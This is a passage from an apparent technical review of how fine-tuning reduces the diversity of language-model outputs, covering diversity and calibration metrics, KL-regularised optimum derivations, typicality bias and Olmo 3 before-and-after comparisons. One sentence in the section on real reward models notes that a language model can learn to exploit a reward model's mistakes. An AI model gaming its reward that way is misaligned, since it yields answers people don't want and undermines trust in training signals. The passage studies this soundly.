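The correction barely changes the score for a small set of answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 2,000 n-grams, the expected number of distinct n-grams is 1,980, so the score changes by 1%. The formula also does not account for the fact that real text repeats words like "the" much sooner than a random draw would. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) raises the vocabulary size to the power $n$, which makes the correction even smaller for word pairs and longer runs.

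Karouzos and colleagues argue that answer length does not explain their results on diversity of meaning. They observe that answers to GSM8K and TruthfulQA average 137 and 142 words, but have mean embedding distances of 0.13 and 0.26. This shows that factors other than length affect embedding distance, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length when two models answer the same question.

Answer length also affects the branching factor, because the model's choices usually narrow as an answer goes on. A longer answer has a larger share of late, predictable tokens, which lowers its average. Yang and colleagues therefore cut answers off at the same length before comparing them.

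A low sampling temperature can make a large difference in diversity between two models look small. Yang and colleagues, sampling mostly at a temperature of 1, found that base models usually had two to five times the branching factor of their fine-tuned versions. On a set of science questions at a temperature of 0.6, Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, had a branching factor of 1.31 before fine-tuning and 1.28 after. The mix of tasks also differed, so temperature may not explain the whole change, but a low temperature does remove much of the variation in a base model's output that fine-tuning could otherwise reduce.

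Using the same temperature for every model can also bias the comparison. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, although the developers of Olmo 3 recommend 1.0 for the base model. Compared with the recommended settings, this lowered the base model's embedding distance by 11% and its n-gram score by 18%. If anything, their results therefore understate how much diversity fine-tuning removed.

Prompt format is harder to equalise. A fine-tuned model normally receives a question inside special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, while a base model receives plain text, so differences between their answers may come from the markers as well as the training. Testing each model with both formats would separate the two effects, although a base model may not treat text with these markers as a conversation.

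Answer quality can distort a diversity score in either direction. Random text scores as very diverse on most measures of wording or embedding distance. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports the opposite error in language-model judges, which tended to rate low-quality answers as less diverse in content, style and perspective.

A separate quality score is therefore necessary, but it can't replace a diversity score. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) points out that a person or model rating outputs one at a time can't notice that they are all the same. A system that returned the same excellent poem for every request would get top marks. In the paper's experiments, a popular automatic quality score tended to improve as the samples became more repetitive.

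### Diversity among correct answers

When answers can be checked, measuring diversity among only the correct ones can give a very different result. On HumanEval's programming tasks, the Olmo 3 base model had a mean embedding distance of 0.41 across all 16 answers but 0.12 across the correct ones.

This method needs at least two correct answers per problem. A weak model produces them mainly on easy problems, while a strong one also does so on many hard problems, so the two averages can cover different problems. Skobelev and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing each model on the same problems before and after training. For stories and advice, a researcher can set a minimum quality score instead, but the result then depends on the judge's taste.

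Pass@k measures whether variety is useful. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a researcher samples $n$ answers and $c$ of them are right, the standard estimate is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct answers out of 16, pass@4 is 45%. The final score is the average over all problems, and it can distinguish models that have the same pass@1. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others has a pass@1 and a pass@16 of 50%, while a model that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1 but a pass@16 of almost 100%.

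Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a success. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options per question gives a pass@16 of 99%. Faulty reasoning can also produce a correct final number. Pass@k does not measure whether the correct answers use different methods, so a model with one reliable method can score the same as a model with five.

### Reading a model's confidence

The joint probability of an answer's tokens is the most direct measure of confidence, but it falls as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each have a joint probability of 35%. Researchers often correct for length by taking the $N$th root, where $N$ is the number of tokens, which gives 90% again in this example. A more serious problem is that the measure covers only one exact wording, and a model may give a fact a high total probability that is split among many phrasings.

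Measuring how often an answer appears across repeated samples avoids this problem if the researcher groups answers that mean the same thing. This takes many times as much compute as generating a single answer, and the measured frequency varies with the sampling temperature.

Semantic entropy uses the same grouping to calculate entropy over meanings instead of strings. Suppose the three earlier phrasings of "Paris" come up 40%, 30% and 20% of the time, and "Lyon" 10%. The entropy is 1.85 bits over the four strings, but 0.47 bits over the two meanings, which have probabilities of 90% and 10%.

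The method used to group answers can greatly change the result. In *The Alignment Tax*, a single-author preprint, Liu (2026) sampled fine-tuned models ten times on each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. All ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions when grouped by shared word pairs, and on 79% when grouped by embeddings. Semantic entropy is zero on every such question, even when the answer is wrong, so it can't be used to detect confident mistakes. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) adds that the measure doesn't account for how far apart the meanings are, so an even split between Paris and Versailles has the same semantic entropy as one between Paris and Tokyo.

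Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that stated confidence is available for almost any task but changes with the wording of the request. It also depends on both having an accurate internal estimate and putting it into words. A model can be well calibrated by its token probabilities and badly calibrated by its statements, or the reverse. Most users see only the text, including any hedging or refusal, so they act on the confidence it expresses.

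### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In this formula, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 70%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. Accuracy in the second bin is 60%, so there is no gap. The error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

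The choice of bins can hide calibration error. For example, a model might get 70% right on 50 answers given with 90% confidence, and 80% right on another 50 given with 60% confidence. The calibration error is 0.2 if each group has its own bin, but zero if all 100 answers share one bin, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 75%.

A model's error can also be zero without its confidence being informative. The model with an error of 0.12 got 66 out of 100 answers right. If it had reported 66% confidence for every answer, its error would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to check.

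The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The original model scores 0.246. It would score 0.224 if its confidence were 66% on every question, and 0.222 if its confidence were 70% on the first group and 60% on the second. Unlike ECE, the Brier score improves when the model's confidence separates the two groups, though only slightly here because they differ so little in accuracy. The score also depends on both calibration and the difficulty of the questions, so scores from different tests are hard to compare.

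A third statistic, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For the same model it is 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected if confidence were assigned at random. Lowering the 90% claims to 70% would fix the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence.

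All of these measures need a confidence figure and a judgment of whether the answer is right. Many benchmarks could supply both, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Olmo 3. Researchers have not agreed on what either input should be for essays and open-ended advice.

### Estimating a distribution and giving the best answer

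Calibration tests often treat the probability that a model generates an answer as its confidence that the answer is right. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that this is a mistake, because a model can serve several goals and each requires different probabilities.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that reports the odds of heads should output "60%". A model that predicts the next toss should output "heads" every time, which makes it right 60% of the time. Outputting "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% of the time would make it right only 52% of the time. A model that continues the sentence "The coin landed on" should match how often writers use each word, and writers may mention heads more often than coins produce it.

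Measuring confidence by how often a model samples an answer can make the most accurate guesser look badly overconfident. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most accurate guesser says "heads" 100% of the time and is right 60% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40. A guesser that says "heads" only 60% of the time is less accurate but perfectly calibrated. No single set of probabilities can both maximise accuracy and match the coin's odds.

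The same applies to facts. Wagner and Abend consider a model that is unsure of an economist's date of birth but assigns one date a higher probability than any other. To be accurate, the model should give that date every time and add "I'm not sure". They therefore reject studies that compare the firmness of a model's wording with its generation probability and treat any gap as a failure to express doubt. On their account, it is unsurprising that instruction tuning worsens calibration as measured by generation probability. Their argument is a more formal version of the early reply to janus that a model should say "probably" every time.

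They also apply the argument to diversity. A model that matched public opinion on the Earth's shape would tell about one user in ten, perhaps quite confidently, that the Earth is flat. This would be wrong for a reference work, though it might be right for a simulated survey.

The argument is sound about what an ideal model would do, but it does not show that generation probabilities are useless as evidence about real models. In the SimpleQA tests, the answers each model gave more often were more likely to be right, so frequency was some evidence of correctness even where it was badly calibrated. The argument also assumes that the user wants the single best answer, which is not the case for someone asking for forty story ideas.

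Wagner and Abend prefer explicit reports of probability for estimating real-world odds, though they accept that a complicated distribution is hard to put into words and that the order of the options can bias the reply. Poor calibration by sample frequency is a fault in a model that is supposed to estimate a distribution, but not necessarily in one that is supposed to give the best answer, for which stated confidence is the fairer test.

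### Measures of consistency

Agreement over repeated samples is the collision probability, the chance that two samples match, so a model with low diversity scores well on it. Yang and colleagues use a related measure, how much a model's test score varies when they redraw the sampled answers. The score can stay the same while the answers change, because a model can be wrong in a different way each time.

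Consistency across rewordings needs to be measured separately. In the earlier example, a model names Sugeno 95% of the time for one wording of a question and somebody else 95% of the time for another. If the remaining 5% of answers give the other name in each case, two samples from the same wording agree 90.5% of the time, and two from different wordings agree 9.5% of the time. Reporting both figures separates random variation from sensitivity to the wording. Somebody also has to check that the rewordings mean the same thing.

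Researchers test consistency on multiple-choice questions by changing the order of the options. Lovering and colleagues found that gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, often picked the first of two options regardless of the odds given in the prompt. A model that always picked the first option would give the same answer each time it was sampled on the same prompt, but its answer would change whenever the options were swapped.

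Agreement can also be high because a model favors one answer. If a model answers "yes" to 90% of all yes-or-no questions, its answers to two unrelated questions will match 82% of the time, so 85% agreement across rewordings would be hardly better than chance. Subtracting the chance rate and dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance gives a fairer figure, here 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17.

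In multi-turn tests, researchers ask a question, challenge the model's answer and count how often the model changes it. Some answers would change even without a challenge. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two independent attempts will differ 32% of the time. Researchers can estimate this background rate by asking again without the challenge. It also matters whether the model moves from wrong to right or from right to wrong, because a model that never changed its answers would be perfectly consistent but would also keep its mistakes when challenged.

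## Mathematical accounts of why training concentrates probability

Reinforcement learning has a mathematical objective, so researchers can work out what a perfectly trained model would do without training one. If that model would give a narrow range of answers, better optimisation will not widen the range.

### Maximising reward alone

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider training that aims only for a high average reward. The best model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several answers if they tie, because any other answer lowers the average, as with the happy endings described earlier. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had tried every possible text.

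Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a document translated may need only the best translation. They still see a use for the full distribution, which can show how uncertain the model is. The most probable output is also often poor.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$:

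$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on answers that were rare at the start. (The logarithms in these formulas are natural ones.) If the starting model writes 60% happy endings and 40% sad ones, a model that drops the sad endings and changes nothing else has a divergence of $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence:

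$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The starting model is usually one that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, rather than the base model.

The best possible model multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward, then divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

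*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. With this in place of $r(y)$, the two terms containing $\pi_0$ cancel and the objective becomes:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training can't change $\beta \log Z$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

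The constant $Z$ disappears from the odds between two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The table applies this to the story endings, with a reward gap of 0.1 and a starting share of 60% happy endings.

| β | Odds of a happy ending multiply by | Happy endings at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 62% |
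| 0.1 | 2.7 | 80% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | 99.997% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ | effectively 100% |

The readers' mild preference is the same in every row, but β determines whether the model writes slightly fewer sad endings or almost none.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as a Bayesian posterior, with the starting model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers changes their relative odds as much as an observation 2.7 times as likely under one answer as under the other.

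This is more exact than Jozdien's suggestion that fine-tuning text is evidence about which world a model should write from. At the optimum, training generally changes both the probability of each context and the answers within it. In the earlier example, a model gives equal weight to an estate agent's letter, which advises buying a home 90% of the time, and a tenants' newsletter, which does so 10% of the time. If the reward for "buy" multiplies its odds by six, the overall share of "buy" rises from 50% to 86%. The letter's probability rises from 50% to 79% because it contains more of the rewarded answer, and the newsletter now advises buying 40% of the time. A prompt that made the newsletter context certain would therefore only partly restore its old advice, if training had rewarded "buy" equally there.

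The comparison with evidence is limited because the strength of real evidence depends on the world, while here the developer sets it by choosing β. Halving β squares the factor that multiplies the odds. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty produces a modest update, and that at the other extreme the update treats the observation as "absolute truth".

Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian view partly because it distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one in training. They also say the KL penalty preserves the original model's fluency and diversity.

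### Small gaps and exact ties

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to argue that in common settings the target distribution is concentrated on one kind of answer, so a correctly trained model loses its variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that when two answers start out equally likely, a small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a gap of 0.1 leaves the lower-scoring answer with practically no chance of appearing. The gap may not reflect a real difference in quality. If a learned reward model scores two equally good stories 0.1 apart by accident, the optimal policy will still almost always produce the higher-scoring one.

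When two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. Ties are normal in RLVR, where every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong answer 0. If a model starts out using one valid method nine times as often as another, it still does so at the optimum. Reducing β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the ratio between the two methods.

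The word "collapse" fits unequal rewards better than ties. A model whose correct answers split 90-10 both before and after training has lost no variety among them. As β approaches zero, the optimum for a pass-or-fail reward becomes the starting model with the wrong answers filtered out. Karouzos and colleagues found that fine-tuning also reduced variety among correct answers, which the result about ties can't explain. The cause must be an earlier stage of training or a failure to reach the optimum.

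Rewards and starting probabilities can also favor different answers. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' small simulations, the more common of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and a starting log-probability of −4.05, while the rarer one had a reward of 1 and a starting log-probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely at the optimum when β is 0.25 ÷ 1.90, or about 0.13. The simulated model did switch from the common answer to the rare one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. A smaller β can therefore make a rare answer more likely, but only if its reward is higher.

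### Whether the direction of the divergence matters

Other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the type of divergence that training minimises. KL divergence is not symmetric. Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, heavily penalises a model for producing answers that are rare in the target, while forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, penalises it for missing answers that are common there. For example, if a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two humps, minimising reverse KL places the curve over one hump, while minimising forward KL spreads it over both. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it implicitly minimises reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) likewise treats the reliance on reverse KL as a neglected part of the problem.

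GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the bell-curve example depends on a curve too simple to match its target. A flexible model can match both humps under either divergence, and the outcome then depends on the shape of the target. They also show that replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one changes the target, so it isn't equivalent to minimising forward KL towards the original target. The new target is $\beta\pi_0(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Under this target too, answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as before training.

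The reply is convincing for a model that reaches its optimum. But the proofs alone don't settle the dispute, because real training stops earlier, and the type of divergence can affect how the model changes during training even if both types lead to the same optimum.

### Changing the target

If the target is the problem, changing the rewards can fix it. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer chooses a threshold for a good answer, and the algorithm picks as its anchor $z$ the good answer that is most likely under the starting model. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards. Every good answer $y$ gets a new one:

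$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta\bigl(\log \pi_0(z) - \log \pi_0(y)\bigr)$$

The bonus is larger for answers that started out rarer, by exactly enough to cancel their disadvantage, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. If the anchor is nine times as likely as another good answer, the less likely answer gets an extra 0.22 at β = 0.1, but only 0.0022 at β = 0.001.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually "1", which the starting model favored. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

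The ordinary runs concentrated probability more than the theory predicts. Because 1 and 2 earned the same reward, their relative odds should have stayed where they were before training. A run that ended with only 1s could be at the optimum only if the model had almost never written 2 before training, and a run that settled on 2 cannot have reached the optimum.

Results on open-ended requests were mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a somewhat smaller model with a learned reward and counted how many functionally different answers it gave to creative prompts. It gave 4.0 before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after training with two standard algorithms, and 4.1 and 4.6 after training with two versions of MARA. But diversity measured by embeddings fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 with every method, including MARA.

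Equal probability for every good answer is also an odd goal for long texts. The formula treats each wording as a separate answer, so an idea with a hundred acceptable phrasings gets a hundred times the probability of an idea with one. A strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly would get as much probability as an excellent one. In practice, MARA works on batches of sampled answers, so it can only raise the probability of answers that the model already produces occasionally.

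### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

An optimum of the form $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$ never gives zero probability to an answer that the starting model could produce. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) rely on this property in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to write flawed reasoning steps and another to detect them, both with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. They argue that these terms prevent mode collapse by keeping the probability of every action above zero.

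The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. At β = 0.01, the model in the table still writes a sad ending about once in 33,000 stories. A user who asked for ten stories a day would wait about nine years on average for a sad ending, and the effective number of endings would be barely above 1.

An entropy bonus preserves variety better than the penalty does because it also flattens the starting distribution. With a bonus coefficient of $c$, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_0^{\beta/(\beta+c)}\, e^{r/(\beta+c)}$, and the exponent on $\pi_0$ is below one. Differences in reward still have an exponential effect, so preserving much variety requires a large coefficient, which also leaves more probability on bad answers.

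### Expected return and the advantage of being common

When training has no KL penalty, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's reasoning version, the optimum is little help in predicting the result. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any split of probability among them is equally good, so the final split depends on the course of training.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified model that applies softmax to one adjustable score for each possible outcome. Training continuously adjusts the scores to raise the expected return, which is the average reward. An outcome's advantage, $a_i$, is its reward minus the current average. Each score rises at a rate of $p_i a_i$, so the odds between two outcomes change as follows:

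$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The probabilities appear on the right-hand side because a model learns only from the answers it samples. If two outcomes are equally good, the model samples the more common one more often, so that outcome gets more reinforcement. This makes it even more common, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and a wrong one has 40%. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Under the equation, the odds between the correct answers grow from 2 to 1 at the start to about 8 to 1 when the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and about 23 to 1 when it has fallen to 0.1%. The imbalance is still growing at that point, although most of the useful learning is over.

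Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is too strong. If all outcomes earn the same reward from the start, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. They also say that a KL penalty only opposes the collapse, but their proof doesn't include a penalty. With a penalty, the unique optimum keeps equally rewarded answers at their starting odds relative to each other. But the pull towards that optimum is weak when β is small, so a training run may end before it has much effect. This could explain why so many of the "1 or 2" runs ended with a single number.

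*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, an earlier forum post, also attributes the problem to the learning rule. It describes an alternative in which the amount of reinforcement is finite and updates stop once the model's predictions of future value are consistent.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes have, and in the simplified model the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. They added the correction to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. The test problems had a known, finite set of valid solutions, and all the runs used a KL penalty. With the correction, the share of valid solutions that GRPO recovered rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90%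 on three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions.

The method needs a way to tell when two answers count as the same outcome, which is easy for a logical expression but hard for a short story. It also estimates probabilities from small groups of samples. On the causal graphs, recovery ranged from 18% to 44% depending on two settings, the group size and the limit on correction size.

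### Typicality bias

These accounts take the rewards as given. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that human ratings are biased towards common answers. They cite psychological research in which people prefer familiar things and judge easily processed statements to be truer and better. If raters behave this way, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will favor conventional text.

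Zhang and colleagues represent this typicality bias as an addition to the true quality of an answer:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of the answer under a base model, used as a measure of how typical the answer is. A positive α means that raters give typical answers extra credit.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, then tested whether the answer that was more likely under a base model tended to have a higher helpfulness rating. It did, and the estimates of α were 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5 Base.

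Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum gives:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Without the bias, training would preserve the starting odds between equally good answers, but the bias raises those odds to a power greater than one, much as lowering the sampling temperature would. One of janus's commenters had proposed this kind of uniform sharpening, and the bias is a possible cause of it. Uniform sharpening still can't explain text-davinci-002's random numbers.

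For example, four equally good answers might start with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the probabilities become roughly 87, 13, 0.8 and 0.01%.

These numbers are not predictions for any real model. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of $N$ tokens, the matching exponent would be $1 + \alpha/(N\beta)$, which at 200 tokens is 1.03 instead of 6.7. The bias can still matter at that length. If two such answers differ by 0.5 in average log-probability per token, it multiplies the odds in favor of the more probable one by about 17. The fit also used base models, whereas preference tuning usually starts from a model that has already learned from example answers.

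The interpretation of α is also open to question. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and a base model may well assign higher probability to clear text. A rater who prefers the clearer answer is not showing a bias. The fit is good evidence that ratings rise with typicality among equally correct answers, but weaker evidence that familiarity alone explains the rise.

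Typicality bias applies to preference tuning and not to RLVR. It does explain something that the result about ties leaves out, namely how variety can shrink among answers of equal quality. Zhang and colleagues also use it to motivate a prompting method, verbalized sampling. (Its results belong with other attempts to recover lost answers.)

### What supervised fine-tuning does instead

In supervised fine-tuning, no reward shifts the target distribution away from the training examples, so a perfectly trained model would be exactly as varied as those examples. Real models learn from limited data, and Skobelev and colleagues derive how the resulting errors change the collision probability.

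Let $p$ be the true probabilities, $q$ the model's probabilities after one training run and $b$ the bias, which is the average of $q$ over many runs minus $p$. The expected gap in collision probability is:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \underbrace{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(q_i)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{2\sum_i p_i b_i}_{\text{alignment}}$$

A positive gap means the model's answers are too uniform. Variance and squared bias can only increase the gap, while the alignment term can increase or reduce it.

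Suppose the examples split 60-40 between happy and sad endings, which gives a collision probability of 0.52. One training run produces a 70-30 model and another a 50-50 model. The two splits average 60-40, but their collision probabilities, 0.58 and 0.50, average 0.54. The extra 0.02 is the variance term. Random errors therefore make the answers less varied on average, even when they favor neither ending.

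If every run produced a 50-50 model, the squared bias would add 0.02 and the alignment term would subtract 0.04, leaving the model too varied. If every run produced a 70-30 model, both terms would be positive and the gap would be 0.06. The alignment term is positive when the model's errors tend to add probability to answers that are already common. Supervised fine-tuning therefore has no built-in tendency to make a model more or less varied, and Skobelev and colleagues' experiments produced errors in both directions.

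They also prove a limit on the size of the gap:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The proof first shows that the collision probabilities of two distributions can't differ by more than the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs of answers. This holds because a collision probability is an average, over pairs of answers, of a similarity between 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality then limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. The divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single answers, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

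For the 60-40 examples and a 70-30 model, the divergence is 0.023, so the gap can be at most 0.15, and it is actually 0.06. Lower cross-entropy on the target population means lower divergence, so enough training on enough representative examples must make the model's output as varied as the examples. More data does not give the same guarantee for preference tuning, as Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge, because the reward and the penalty still define a different target.

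The bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1, because two collision probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.01 per token reaches 1 after 100 tokens. The bound is therefore useful for a survey question with a one-token answer, but probably not for a story.

### Finite training, real rewards and new prompts

Training may never reach the optimum that the proofs describe. Developers often stop once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that adding an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping early. PPO also restrains the model by limiting the size of each step. The KL penalty's weight, β, is therefore an unreliable guide to how concentrated the final model's probabilities will be.

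Stopping early doesn't necessarily protect variety either. Dropping every sad ending in the earlier example produces a divergence of only 0.51. Changes to common features of a text add little divergence, so a model can lose one of two common endings while staying close to its starting point.

Korbak and colleagues also point out that in one set of RLHF experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The Bayesian view doesn't explain this regularity.

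Real reward models also introduce errors. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which pairs of annotators agreed on the better answer only 68% and 72% of the time, so a reward may have no single set of preferences to represent. A reward model trained on such choices is an approximation, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. The formula still describes the optimum for the flawed reward, but that optimum may concentrate probability on answers people don't want.

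Most of these derivations also assume that training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on advice can change how it writes fiction. The optimum can't be used to predict what the model will write for a prompt unlike anything in training, such as janus's 4chan story, because the objective never included a reward for that prompt.

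## Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

Researchers measure how much fine-tuning reduces the variety of a model's outputs in practice by giving the same prompts to a base model and its fine-tuned versions. janus could not isolate this effect by comparing davinci with text-davinci-002, because their pretraining also differed. Some developers now publish both the base and fine-tuned versions of a model, and a few also publish versions from the stages in between, so outsiders can see at which stage variety declines.

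### Early comparisons

*Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a reward model picks one, which changes the output without further training. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the results, RLHF made summaries less varied on several measures of wording and meaning, both for the same text and across different texts. On instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety.

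Christiano described a model whose outputs were similar across prompts: it put a wedding in every story. A researcher who compares only answers to a single prompt would miss this similarity.

The gap between the two tasks is consistent with the formula for the optimum, in which the loss of variety depends on differences in reward. Those differences may be large for summaries and small for answers to general instructions. Given this gap, a result on one task is a poor guide to results on another.

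*Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) supports janus's original observation about random numbers, which the follow-up on OpenAI's models had put in doubt. The result doesn't show that base models are better in general, because a narrow range of answers hurts performance most on tasks that require randomness or creativity.

Researchers disagreed about which stage of fine-tuning narrows a model's outputs. Karouzos and colleagues list three incompatible answers: Peeperkorn and colleagues attributed the narrowing to DPO in stories, O'Mahony and colleagues to the reward step in creative tasks, and Dang and colleagues to SFT in reasoning. None of the three studies had separated the training method from the data used with it.

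### Three training sequences from one base model

Olmo 3 allows a better comparison because its developers trained three lines of models from the same base model. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these models, all with 7 billion parameters. Their 15 tasks cover summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested values. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and all had 16 answers per prompt.

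Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. They were trained with SFT on examples from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO and RLVR. Models in the Instruct line went through the same three stages but answer directly, and their SFT examples come from more sources, including several OpenAI models. The six models in the RL-Zero line were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, and differ in their rewards or length of training.

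The table shows how each stage changed the average difference in meaning between two answers, as measured by embeddings. The changes are in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Share of base model's variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

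The effective number of answers, measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. For stories, it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. It ended at 1.3 for the Think model's solutions to GSM8K problems, so 16 solutions had hardly more variety in meaning than one.

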